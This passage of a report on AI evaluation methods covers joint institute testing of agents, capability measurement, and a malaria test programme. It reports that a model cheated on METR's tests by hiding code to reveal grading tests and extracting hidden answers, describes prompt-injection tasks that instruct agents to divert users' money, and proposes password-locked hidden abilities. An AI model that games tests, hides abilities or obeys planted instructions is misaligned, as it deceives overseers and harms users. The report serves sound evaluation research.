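The same nine participants published a third exercise for the network's meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). It tested agents, which are models that plan, use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two sets of tests. Singapore led the first, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the second, on cyberattacks.

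Singapore gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. These were the earlier ten, minus Cantonese and Malay, plus Hindi. Some tasks were plainly malicious. Others were innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to someone else. The tools were simulated, so the agents' actions had no real consequences.

Model A passed about 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. Model B averaged about 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. On 156 tasks, a result near 46% has a 95% margin of error of nearly 8 points either way from sampling alone, so many of the differences between languages may be noise. The results also come from a single run.

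These pass rates measure both safety and the ability to use the tools. An agent that failed an innocent task because it couldn't use the tools could receive the same "fail" as one that leaked a password. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English ended in such execution failures. Translation made this worse, because translators sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, which broke the tool. One laboratory's agents might therefore appear safer than another's only because it translated the code more carefully.

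The judge models did worse than in the second exercise. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The models and tasks had changed, so the two exercises aren't strictly comparable, but an agent's record of actions is probably harder to judge than a single reply. People also disagreed with each other. For example, some annotators forced a doubtful case into pass or fail, while others marked it "not applicable". The organisers had learned from the previous round and kept the judge models' verdicts off the annotators' main worksheet to avoid influencing the annotators.

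For the cyber tests, UK AISI, the European Union's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on two public sets of hacking exercises, InterCode (79 tasks) and Cybench (40 harder tasks). The three bodies first ran baseline tests, with ten attempts per task, to make sure their set-ups were consistent. Each then changed some settings to see which ones affected the results.

| What they changed | What happened |
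|---|---|
| The set of tasks | The largest effect. Model E solved about 68% of InterCode and 11% of Cybench with the standard prompt |
| Temperature (how randomly the model picks its next word) | Higher values lowered Model E's success rate but hardly affected Model F's |
| Limit on text per attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) | Almost no extra successes |
| Instructions to the agent | No significant effect overall, though one version cut Model F's InterCode score from 56.5% to 50.8% |
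| Removing one of the agent's tools | No significant effect overall, because the agents usually found a way round it |

The small effects are encouraging because laboratories could differ somewhat in these settings and still get similar results. But the effects may be larger for other models. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the work, cautions that a low text limit could hold back more capable models. It also names Model F as the one that got worse at higher temperatures, but the detailed results show that it was Model E.

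Even the temperature result is hard to interpret. The testers had used two other settings to restrict Model F to its more likely next words, but had left Model E unrestricted. Raising the temperature could therefore make Model E's output much more erratic than Model F's. The difference in how the models responded to temperature may come from the models themselves or only from these settings.

Faults in the test environment were a more serious problem. One InterCode task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. In another task, the agents couldn't download a file that opened in an ordinary browser, and both models failed all ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. Many of these tasks were still solvable, so the faults don't explain every failure, but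 they may have made both models look weaker than they were. Three laboratories that use the same faulty task will also agree with each other, so reproducible results don't show that the task is sound.

Model F solved some InterCode tasks on one attempt and failed them on another. This happened on 45 of the 79 tasks, and on 39 for Model E. A laboratory that tried each task once would get quite a different list of solved tasks if it repeated the test, even if the overall score stayed similar. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty in the overall score fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so ten attempts gave little more precision than five.

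### Testing the methods instead of the models

All three exercises mainly tested the methods. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the aim of the third as improving testing methods, not ranking models. The design of all three fits this aim, since the first knowingly used easy benchmarks and the other two hid which model got which score. The results are therefore a poor guide to any product. A buyer can't decide what to avoid from a 46% pass rate for an unnamed agent with simulated tools and imperfect translations, and citing that rate as a government finding that AI agents are unsafe would be misleading.

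The AI institutes' exercises therefore resemble the ITRAP+10 round robins more than the campaign that tested 79 detectors. The ITRAP+10 governments tested the products first and then looked more closely at why laboratories' results differed. The AI institutes have started with the methods, which is probably the better order when a parser can change a score by six points.

Even as tests of methods, the second and third exercises could show only part of what a round robin shows, because the institutes mostly divided the work instead of duplicating it. Singapore generated the main results in every language, different institutes judged different languages, and the three bodies in the cyber tests varied different settings. This was an efficient way to find many sources of error, but estimating the variance between laboratories requires several of them to measure the same thing independently. The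 institutes did duplicate some work, for example when Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's judgments of the English answers in the third exercise.

The network doesn't seem to have held a fourth exercise by early October 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's members met in Seoul that summer, completed their first guidance document, and plan further guidance with particular attention to agents. South Korea and Singapore ran their own joint test of whether agents leak sensitive data during routine work when nobody is trying to make them do so, according to Werner (2026) in *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage*.

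A proper proficiency test for AI laboratories would be fairly easy to organise in some respects. Every laboratory can have an exact copy of an open model, which doesn't wear out or get damaged in transit. An organiser could send each laboratory the same model and tasks, and collect the scores before any laboratory saw another's results. It could also send them a fixed set of transcripts, already judged by a panel of experts, to find out how much of the disagreement comes from scoring.

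Frontier models are hard to test against a reference value because nobody knows the best they can do, whereas a calibration laboratory knows what dose it gave a dosemeter. An organiser could partly solve this problem by training an open model to hide a known ability unless the prompt contains a password, then seeing which laboratories can elicit the ability without it. This would test their elicitation skill against a known answer, though an ability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one a tester has overlooked.

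## Whether AI capabilities are stable enough to measure

Several laboratories could agree on a model's score and still give a buyer little to go on, if the developer changes the model a week later or the score depends on a setting that all the laboratories happened to share. Current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Critics can turn this into an argument against trials of frontier models altogether. On this argument, a trial gives a usable verdict only if four conditions hold:

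1. The item tested is the item in use.
2. The testers have defined exactly what they want to measure.
3. The result holds under small changes of procedure.
4. The result stays true long enough for someone to act on it.

Frontier models supposedly fail all four, so a trial of them could not give a usable verdict.

The conclusion follows if the conditions must be met strictly, but each can be met to a degree, and detector trials don't fully meet them either. ITRAP+10 used different radioactive sources in different laboratories and published its findings after makers had probably changed their products. Conditions strict enough to rule out AI trials might rule out ITRAP+10 too. Unstable products and unstable tests also need separate remedies, because freezing a model keeps it from changing but doesn't repair a faulty test.

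### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Most customers use a frontier model over the internet, on computers the developer controls. The developer can replace the weights, adjust the filters or rewrite the model's standing instructions without changing the product's name, and customers may not notice. By contrast, a detector a border agency bought in 2014 works the same way until it wears out or someone repairs or updates it.

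The detectors on sale were less constant, because makers probably improved them after the trial, as the Joint Research Centre expected. The Nuclear Security Summit counted better products among the campaign's benefits. The trial's results therefore probably went out of date partly because the trial led makers to improve their detectors.

This did limited damage because makers can often change one part of a detector without affecting the rest. The campaign found that many instruments had poor manuals, and a maker who rewrote the manual would not have changed the time to alarm. One who replaced the neutron sensor would have to repeat the neutron tests but perhaps not the gamma tests. A language model is harder to divide up this way. Extra training on medical questions adjusts many of the same weights that the model uses to write code, so nobody can be sure which earlier results still hold without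 rerunning the tests.

Testers sometimes choose a version that customers can't get. OpenAI (2026) explains that some outside cyber evaluations use lowered safeguards to measure what the model could do without them. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it received both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer restrictions. Testing without safeguards shows what an attacker might do after getting round them, while testing with safeguards shows what an ordinary user gets. Both are reasonable to measure, but testers have to make clear in their report which one they measured. A result obtained without safeguards still holds if the developer later changes only a filter.

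The usual remedy is to test a fixed snapshot and name it in the verdict. AI testers have an advantage here, because every copy of a snapshot has the same weights, while three units of the same detector could perform quite differently. But the verdict is useful only to customers who still use that snapshot, and developers withdraw old models. Developers also need to be able to fix security faults without waiting months for a laboratory.

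Frontier models often aren't stable enough to measure today, mainly because of how companies sell them. A contract could fix much of this. The developer could promise to keep selling the tested snapshot under its own label for a set period, and to announce any change to the software around it.

### What a capability score measures

"Capability" can mean the best performance anyone could get from a model, its typical performance in some setting, or the performance a tester observed. The model that completed UK AISI's simulated cyberattack in 3 of 10 attempts had an observed success rate of 30%, but its long-run rate under the same conditions could have been quite different. Its best possible rate, with a better harness and more computation, could have been higher than either, and ten attempts with one set-up aren't enough to show how much higher.

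Cognitive scientists distinguish between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity is displayed on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she misunderstands the question. Similarly, a model may be unable to answer in the required format even though it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the other options. A single pass or failure therefore doesn't prove whether the capacity is there.

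Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators can't get from a score to a capability without a theory of how the two are related. Most benchmarks, they say, silently borrow the simplest theory from the testing of people, in which a score is a true value plus random error. The errors average out over many questions. For AI models, Jo and Wilson suggest something more like this:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

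Here φᵢ is the score on question i, θᵢ is the model's underlying capability on that question, and εᵢ is random error. The other terms are systematic shifts caused by the wording of the question (s), settings such as temperature (r), and the context, including the developer's instructions (g). If testers vary the wording enough, asking more questions may average out its effects. But the settings and the context stay the same throughout a run, so their effects remain, just as a laboratory's bias remains when the laboratory repeats a measurement.

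To metrologists, who study measurement, such a score can be useful even if it has no meaning apart from the procedure, because the same is true of some useful physical quantities. *Traceability of Industrial Rockwell, Brinell, Vickers and Knoop Hardness Measurements* (Low, Germak and Herrmann, 2010) points out that hardness is not a fundamental property of a material, and the only way to measure it is to follow a defined test.

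In a Rockwell test, a machine presses a hard point or ball into the metal with a small force and records the depth. It then applies a larger force for a set time, returns to the small one and records the depth again. On the C scale, which engineers use for hard steel, the result is

HRC = 100 − d/0.002

where d is the increase in depth in millimetres. An increase of 0.080 mm gives a hardness of 60. If the machine holds the larger force for longer, the metal creeps, the point sinks a little further and the number falls. Neither number is the steel's "real" hardness, but suppliers and customers rely on such numbers all the time.

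Perrier (2025) takes a similar view of AI in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that what counts as a capability depends on the measuring operations and scales people choose. On this view, a score of 62.7% on a particular test with a particular harness is like a hardness of 60 on the Rockwell C scale. ASTM, a standards organisation, defines 30 Rockwell scales with different forces and indenters, so a hardness number means little without the name of its scale. A standard for AI could likewise require every score to be reported with its harness, budget and scoring rule.

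Hardness testing needed more than labels to become reliable, so national laboratories measured how much the result changes when each part of the procedure changes. *Determination of test cycle sensitivity coefficients for the Rockwell HRA hardness scale* (Low and Machado, 2018) reports these measurements for the three periods in which the machine holds the force steady. The metal creeps quickly at first and then slows down, so a small timing error matters less after a long hold. According to *Developing definitions of conventional hardness tests for use by National Metrology Institutes* (Low, Germak and colleagues, 2021), an international working group of national laboratories therefore chose the longest holding times that the industrial standards allow.

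AI testers can look for a similar region where the score levels off, but they don't always find one. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyber test by UK AISI in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. In the network's third joint exercise, however, doubling the budget produced almost no extra successes for two open models. The budget's effect evidently depends on the model and the task, so testers can't measure it once and apply the result to every product.

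Hardness laboratories also check their machines on reference blocks, pieces of metal whose hardness another laboratory has already measured. AI laboratories could use an open model with fixed weights in the same way. If a laboratory's harness gave the reference model an unexpected score, the laboratory would know that something was wrong. But Low and colleagues warn that good results on a block of one material and hardness don't guarantee good results on others. Errors that cancel out on one block may not cancel out on another. Similarly, a harness that gives the right score for a weak open model might still cut off a stronger model that needs longer to reason.

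Defining a capability by its test lets two laboratories compare AI products without agreeing on what intelligence is, provided they use the same harness, budget and scoring rule. This approach is much less useful for supporting claims about risk. Engineers know from long experience how a steel tool's hardness affects its wear, but nobody has comparable experience relating scores on a cyber test to attacks on real networks. Attackers also won't keep to the prescribed harness. Some models now look for ways to raise their own scores, a problem that doesn't arise when testing steel.

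OpenAI suggests choosing the test procedure according to the claim. To claim that one system outperforms another, testers should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use a shared harness or a standard set of harnesses. To estimate what a system can do at its best, they should use the strongest credible set-up, and to test safeguards, the strongest credible attack. OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, but its suggestion seems right, and it would supply the missing definition. One trial may then need to publish several scores for the same model, one for each kind of claim.

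### How much the procedure changes the result

In September 2026, OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same test, ARC-AGI-3. The test is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve every game, but the score also depends on how few actions the player takes compared with a human baseline.

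ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, tested GPT-6 Astra on games from its semi-private set. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives results for two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
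| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures are the best in each column, and they come from different effort settings. The gap is about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort.

The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which shortens a long history while aiming to keep the important parts. OpenAI had already tried both features on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every action and dropped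 the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

OpenAI benefits from a harness that raises its scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirmed that memory matters a great deal. A programmer can turn memory on or off by changing two settings, but without it the model is like someone playing a long game who forgets their reasoning after each move. A model with memory and the same model without it are effectively different products, so the gap in scores doesn't show that Astra's ability fluctuates.

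ARC Prize therefore treats the harnesses as measuring different things. The Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare when all of them get the same minimal support. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. A customer who will use those features learns more from the Provider Adapter scores, while someone choosing between developers may learn more from the Standard scores. ARC Prize now plans to publish both.

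Reasoning effort also affects Astra's scores much more with the Standard harness, where they vary by 45 points, than with the adapter, where they vary by only about 3. A hardness laboratory would normally prefer the steadier conditions, but the adapter scores may be steady only because they are close to 100% and have little room to rise. With the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, so a standard could not assume that a higher setting gives a better result.

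Readers can easily overlook which harness produced a score. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%. TNW admitted making this mistake in its own coverage. The comparison greatly exaggerated Astra's lead, though Astra was also far ahead on the Standard harness.

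METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced an even wider spread without any change of harness. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It gives the model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve of roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β measures how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half.

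Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR's estimate therefore depended on how it treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
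|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The three estimates differ because, when a model cheats on a task, the tester doesn't find out whether it could have completed the task honestly. Counting every such attempt as a failure assumes that it never could have, and counting them all as successes assumes that it always could have. All three estimates come from the same recorded attempts by the same model, so the spread doesn't reflect a change in the product or luck between runs.

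The effect was so large because the test has few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so a small change in how METR scores those tasks can tilt the whole curve. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. Fitting a curve of the form above through both points gives a time horizon of about 13 hours. If the success rate on the 16-hour tasks rises to 70%, the horizon rises to about 140 hours, far longer than any task in this example.

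A standard could set in advance how to treat cheating, which would bring laboratories' results closer together, but it couldn't supply the missing information. It would be better to fix the tasks and run them again, or to change the instructions, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often models cheat. The problem was smaller with an earlier model, GPT-5.4. OpenAI says that excluding successes achieved by cheating lowered METR's estimate for that model from about 13 hours to about 6.

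METR does not regard any of its three figures for Sol as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It reasonably based this on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared, rather than on its own test.

### How long a result stays true

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of unpublished, research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. OpenAI rounds this to 98% and says the model has reached the test's ceiling. ITRAP+10 published its public summary more than four years after its first tests. An AI report with the same delay would now describe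 models from before ChatGPT.

Epoch also changed the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch found faults in two of them in January 2026. One fault was in the grading software, so Epoch could re-grade answers that models had already given. The other was in the problem itself, so Epoch had to rerun it on every model that had scored over 10%. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all tiers.

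The corrected version of FrontierMath came out in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones, which left 43 of the original 50. Experts had written and vetted these problems, yet 19 needed correction or removal. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcements, says that the corrections to the full benchmark raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

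Changes to the test account for at most about 30 points of the rise from 5% to 97.6%. The best model of July 2025 solved two or three of the 50 problems. Even if it would also have solved all 12 corrected problems, which is very unlikely, it would have had at most 15 right out of 43, or 35%. Better models presumably account for most of the more than 60 points that remain. OpenAI helped to fund FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which may also have contributed. There is no evidence here that it trained Astra on them, but the arrangement falls short of the secrecy that a blind trial would need.

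The older models did not improve during those 14 months, so a snapshot that scored 5% in July 2025 would score about the same today with the same problems, harness and budget. But the general finding that AI models could solve almost none of these problems went out of date. ITRAP+10 also produced both a detailed report on each instrument and general findings about each class. For AI, a finding about "frontier models" may last only until the next release, even though a report on one snapshot can stay accurate for years.

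Some conclusions about a fixed snapshot can go out of date too. OpenAI nearly tripled Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by turning on two settings, without changing the weights. A report that the lower score was the most Sol could do would have been wrong. Users may also find new ways around a model's safeguards, much as malaria parasites can become resistant to a drug that hasn't changed.

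A test also can't rank the leading models or show further progress once they all score nearly perfectly. By September 2026 this had happened to FrontierMath Tier 4, and to ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter. Radiation detectors have a similar limit, because a very strong field can overwhelm the sensor. The standards therefore require an over-range indication, so that a reading of zero doesn't mislead the user. METR similarly warns that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

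Testers may still learn something from a test even when models score near the maximum on it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that the transcripts of such tests contain signs of how capable a model is, and that the best of the methods tried was to have a judge compare transcripts in pairs. In some domains, these signs appeared in the model's reasoning and tool use but not in its messages. Harder tasks are still necessary, because developers of closed models often withhold the reasoning, and a judge's preference between two transcripts does not show whether either model meets a set standard.

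Changing a test disrupts comparisons less if testers run some of the same models on both versions. METR re-evaluated models when it expanded its tasks and moved to new testing software, and Epoch added scores on the corrected problems for a selection of notable models. Testers can do this only while the old model snapshots are available. They should also keep full transcripts so they can correct grading mistakes, as Epoch did in January, without running the models again.

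### Ranges, lower bounds and expiry dates

Testers can report instability honestly by giving a range instead of a single score. The range has to cover reasonable differences in procedure as well as chance. METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours for Sol allows for chance, but METR calculated it by counting cheating as failure, so it contains neither of METR's other two estimates.

The closer a product is to a threshold, the more stable the measurement needs to be. Suppose a government wants extra precautions for any model with a time horizon above 4 hours. All three of METR's estimates exceed that, as do the lower ends of both published intervals, so the model would qualify despite the wide range. If the threshold were 50 hours, the estimates would fall on both sides of it, and the test couldn't show whether the model needed the precautions.

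Ranges cost more to produce. In ARC Prize's results for Astra, running one model on one test with 12 combinations of harness and effort cost about $360,000. Varying everything in a joint trial of a dozen models would be too expensive. The trial might use one prescribed set-up for all the models and test other set-ups only for those that come close to a pass mark.

Evaluators can also treat a score as a lower bound. If a model completes a cyberattack without cheating, no later discovery about harnesses will change the fact that it can. OpenAI recommends this reading when performance is still rising at the largest budget tested. It also recommends reporting the expected cost per success, because a low success rate may not protect anyone. If each attempt costs $100 and one in 20 succeeds, an attacker pays $2,000 per success on average, which many could afford.

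A lower bound on a model's capability can justify alarm but gives little reassurance, because "at least 11 hours" is compatible with 1,000. A buyer who wants to know that a model can't help with an attack needs an upper bound. A model's failure on a test provides one only if the testers tried about as hard as a real attacker would and the model didn't hold back because it recognised the test. Some high scores aren't lower bounds. METR's figure of over 270 hours for Sol counts cheating as success, so Sol's true horizon could be well below it.

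An expiry date marks when readers should stop relying on a result. The right period depends on the claim. If the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 had followed a smooth S-shaped curve between July 2025 and September 2026, it would have passed 50% after about six months. A July 2025 finding that no model could solve half the problems would then have needed to expire in less than six months. In practice, progress comes in jumps when developers release new models, so even a short period could prove too long.

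For a particular product, it makes more sense to retest in response to specific events. These should include new weights, a new harness, weaker safeguards, a much larger budget, or a credible report that someone has got much better performance from the same snapshot. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that assessments increasingly need to disclose the system tested, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the validity checks. This record would also show what to monitor, because a change to any item could undermine the result.

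The tester can't rely entirely on the developer to report changes, but it can check for them itself. Suppose it asks the public service 500 harmless questions on the day of the trial and again a month later, and the number of correct answers falls from 400 to 380. If the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples, the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors and could easily be chance. The tester learns more by comparing the answers question by question. If 30 went from right to wrong and only 10 from wrong to right, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 450 times. The service has probably changed, so the tester has grounds to ask the developer what happened.

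This check is cheap enough to run every week, although running it that often will occasionally raise a false alarm. It could also miss the most important change, because a developer might alter how the model handles dangerous requests without affecting its answers to harmless ones. Asking the dangerous questions every week would catch more changes but would also reveal those questions to the developer.

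## Who runs the tests, who gets access and what is published

A tester that notices a change in a commercial AI service can ask the developer what happened, but the developer doesn't have to answer. The developer may also decide whether the tester gets access to the next model. So even a tester with no stake in the result can depend on the developer for information and access.

That dependence can arise in five areas: money, choice of product, access, control of the test and freedom to publish. A laboratory that relies on makers' fees may hesitate to fail their products. If the maker picks the unit for testing, it may pick an unusually good one. A maker that can refuse access can avoid a test it expects to fail, and a maker that sets the test conditions can choose those that favour its product. If the maker can veto publication, buyers will mostly see good results. Few programmes are strongly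 independent in all five areas, but one that tested malaria kits came fairly close and published far more than ITRAP+10 did.

### How the malaria programme worked

A malaria rapid test is a strip that shows a coloured line if a drop of blood contains certain parasite proteins. Most tests detect histidine-rich protein 2 (HRP2), which comes only from *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite. Others detect lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), which all malaria parasites that infect humans produce, including the other common species, *Plasmodium vivax*. Rapid tests reached the market in the early 1990s, when many countries that needed them had weak regulation, and buyers soon heard that some worked much better than others.

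From 2008 to 2018, the World Health Organization (WHO), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics (FIND), a nonprofit, compared malaria rapid diagnostic tests in eight rounds. Cunningham, Jones and colleagues (2019) describe the programme's methods and results in *A review of the WHO malaria rapid diagnostic test product testing programme*. Several of them helped to run the programme, so their praise for it should be given somewhat less weight. But their product counts and final-round scores match those in WHO's *Malaria Rapid Diagnostic Test Performance* (2018).

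The partners collected blood from patients in 12 countries, confirmed the species of parasite in each sample and measured how much of each protein it contained. They then diluted the samples to 200 and 2,000 parasites per microlitre. The lower concentration is close to what a test must detect to identify malaria reliably in many places. The main panel had about 100 samples of *P. falciparum*, 35 of *P. vivax* and 100 without malaria. Half of the malaria-free samples contained other infections or immune factors, so that the partners could check whether these caused false positives.

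Each maker had to supply more than 1,000 tests from two production lots. CDC first screened the products on parasites grown in the laboratory, and 327 of the 332 went on to the main panel. The first-round edition of WHO's *Malaria Rapid Diagnostic Test Performance* describes the evaluation as blinded. *Impact of Plasmodium falciparum gene deletions on malaria rapid diagnostic test performance* (Gatton, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2020) explains that technicians in the last round did not know the order of the samples. Blinding matters because a test line can be very faint, and someone who expects a positive result is more likely to see one.

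The main measure was the panel detection score. The laboratory ran four tests on each low-density sample, two from each lot, and counted the sample as detected only if all four were positive. In WHO's worked example, 9 of 12 tests on three samples are positive, but only one sample is positive all four times, so the score is 33% instead of 75%. If each test had an independent 95% chance of detecting each sample, the product would score 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The score therefore penalises inconsistent products, whereas ITRAP+10 often passed a product when two of three units passed.

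In 2009 WHO recommended that buyers choose products that scored at least 50% at the lower density, with a false-positive rate below 10% and fewer than 5% invalid results. It raised the minimum score to 75% in 2012. The limit on false positives proved necessary. One product scored 50% on *P. falciparum* and 0% on *P. vivax* in the fourth round. When its maker resubmitted it for the fifth, it scored 92% and 100%, but its false-positive rate on blood from healthy people had risen from 1.3% to 77%.

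### Whether the products improved

The table compares the first and last rounds. Cunningham and colleagues seem to have applied the 2012 criteria to both.

| Requirement | Round 1 (2008) | Round 8 (2016–2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 75% on *P. falciparum* | 18 of 41 | 30 of 34 |
| Score of at least 75% on *P. vivax* | 6 of 25 | 22 of 24 |
| All criteria | 11 of 41 (26.8%) | 27 of 34 (79.4%) |

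These are different sets of products, and the rise seems to have come both from makers improving their tests and from those with poor tests no longer submitting them. Makers voluntarily resubmitted 53 products, whose scores rose by an average of 9.7 percentage points on *P. falciparum* and 35.5 points on *P. vivax*. Of these, 18 went from failing to passing and 2 from passing to failing. Paracheck Pf, for example, scored 54% in the first round and 96% in the fourth. Makers are more likely to resubmit a product after a bad result, and some of those results will have been bad luck, but luck can hardly explain an average gain of 35 points on *P. vivax*.

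From the fifth round, WHO also required makers to resubmit each product within five years. Over four rounds, 98 products came due and makers resubmitted only 19. WHO removed the others from its summary list and would no longer buy them. The 19 did slightly worse on *P. falciparum* than before, with a median fall of 6.8 points. This makes it unlikely that the voluntary group improved because the panel had become easier, and suggests that most of the improvement came from makers who had a reason to change something.

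They had a reason because WHO published the results under each product's name and code, and the main public buyers acted on them. Between 2009 and 2019, those buyers would buy only tests that WHO recommended. Cunningham and colleagues cite surveys of manufacturers in which products scoring at least 75% made up 23% of sales in 2007, 57% in 2009, 78% in 2010 and 93% in 2014. No comparable market went without such a programme, so nobody can say how much would have changed anyway, but the timing is consistent with the programme having had an effect. Prices fell over the same period. The programme ended with the eighth round, but the link to purchasing remains. The Global Fund's *List of Rapid Diagnostic Test (RDT) Kits for Malaria* (2025) still gives WHO's assessment, which now includes the laboratory evaluation, as one way a test can qualify for the Fund's grants.

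Publication also led many makers to correct their instructions. In the first round, technicians read each test at the earliest time given in the instructions and again a little later, and the later reading was often better. These makers then changed the reading time from 15 minutes to 20.

The programme was independent in most respects. UNITAID, an international health agency, funded the final round through FIND. The partners controlled the panels and the scoring, and they published poor results as well as good ones. WHO barred makers from using the reports in advertising. The programme's weak point was that makers chose the two lots to be tested. Buyers could compensate by sending a sample of each lot they bought to a laboratory, but *Ten Years of Universal Testing* reports that buyers now have lots tested only case by case, which weakens that safeguard. The programme also relied mainly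 on one laboratory, CDC's, so it gave less evidence than ITRAP+10 about whether different laboratories would agree.

### When the parasite changed

The partners had admitted a sample to the panel only if it contained a minimum amount of the proteins the tests look for. This was a reasonable way to give every product the same task, but the partners could not use the panel to measure how a test would perform if one of those proteins was missing. Some *P. falciparum* parasites have lost the gene for one of them, HRP2. Researchers first reported these parasites in Peru, and later found them in up to 80% of patients with symptoms at two hospitals in Eritrea.

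For the eighth round, the partners added 40 samples without HRP2. Seven came from patients in Peru and the rest were dilutions of three strains grown in the laboratory. Some of these parasites still produced HRP3, a similar protein that many HRP2 tests also pick up. Gatton and colleagues report how often the products gave a positive result for *P. falciparum*:

| What the product uses to detect *P. falciparum* | Ordinary parasites | HRP2 missing | HRP2 and HRP3 missing |
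|---|---|---|---|
| HRP2, in a test for this species only (4 products) | 96.0% | 69.9% | 6.3% |
| HRP2, in a test that also detects other species (17) | 92.5% | 35.2% | 0.0% |
| LDH specific to this species, alone or with other proteins (9) | 93.8% | 59.1% | 63.9% |
| LDH common to all species (2) | 99.5% | 96.0% | 95.1% |

(Each figure is the median for the group.)

If a fifth of the infections in a district lacked both proteins, a typical product from the first row would detect about 0.8 × 96.0% + 0.2 × 6.3% = 78% of low-density infections, even though the product had not changed. The panel was too small and came from too few places to predict results in any particular country, but a fall from 96% to 6% is large enough to be convincing even with a small panel.

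Where the missing genes cause HRP2 tests to miss at least 5% of infections and no suitable prequalified product exists, WHO's *Rapid diagnostic tests* now asks buyers to choose a product that scores at least 75% on both the panel with HRP2 and the panel without it. Only two products in the eighth round met this standard, and neither can distinguish *P. falciparum* from other malaria species.

The earlier criteria may have made the problem worse. HRP2 tests did best on the original panel, so buyers who followed the scores bought more of them. By about 2020, 15 of the 16 malaria tests that WHO had prequalified relied on HRP2 to detect *P. falciparum*, according to *Prevalence of Plasmodium falciparum lacking histidine-rich proteins 2 and 3*. An evaluation that decides what people buy can push a whole market towards the same weakness, which the evaluators then have to look for outside their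 own panel. In this case, researchers who studied patients in the field raised the warning.

### What AI testers depend on

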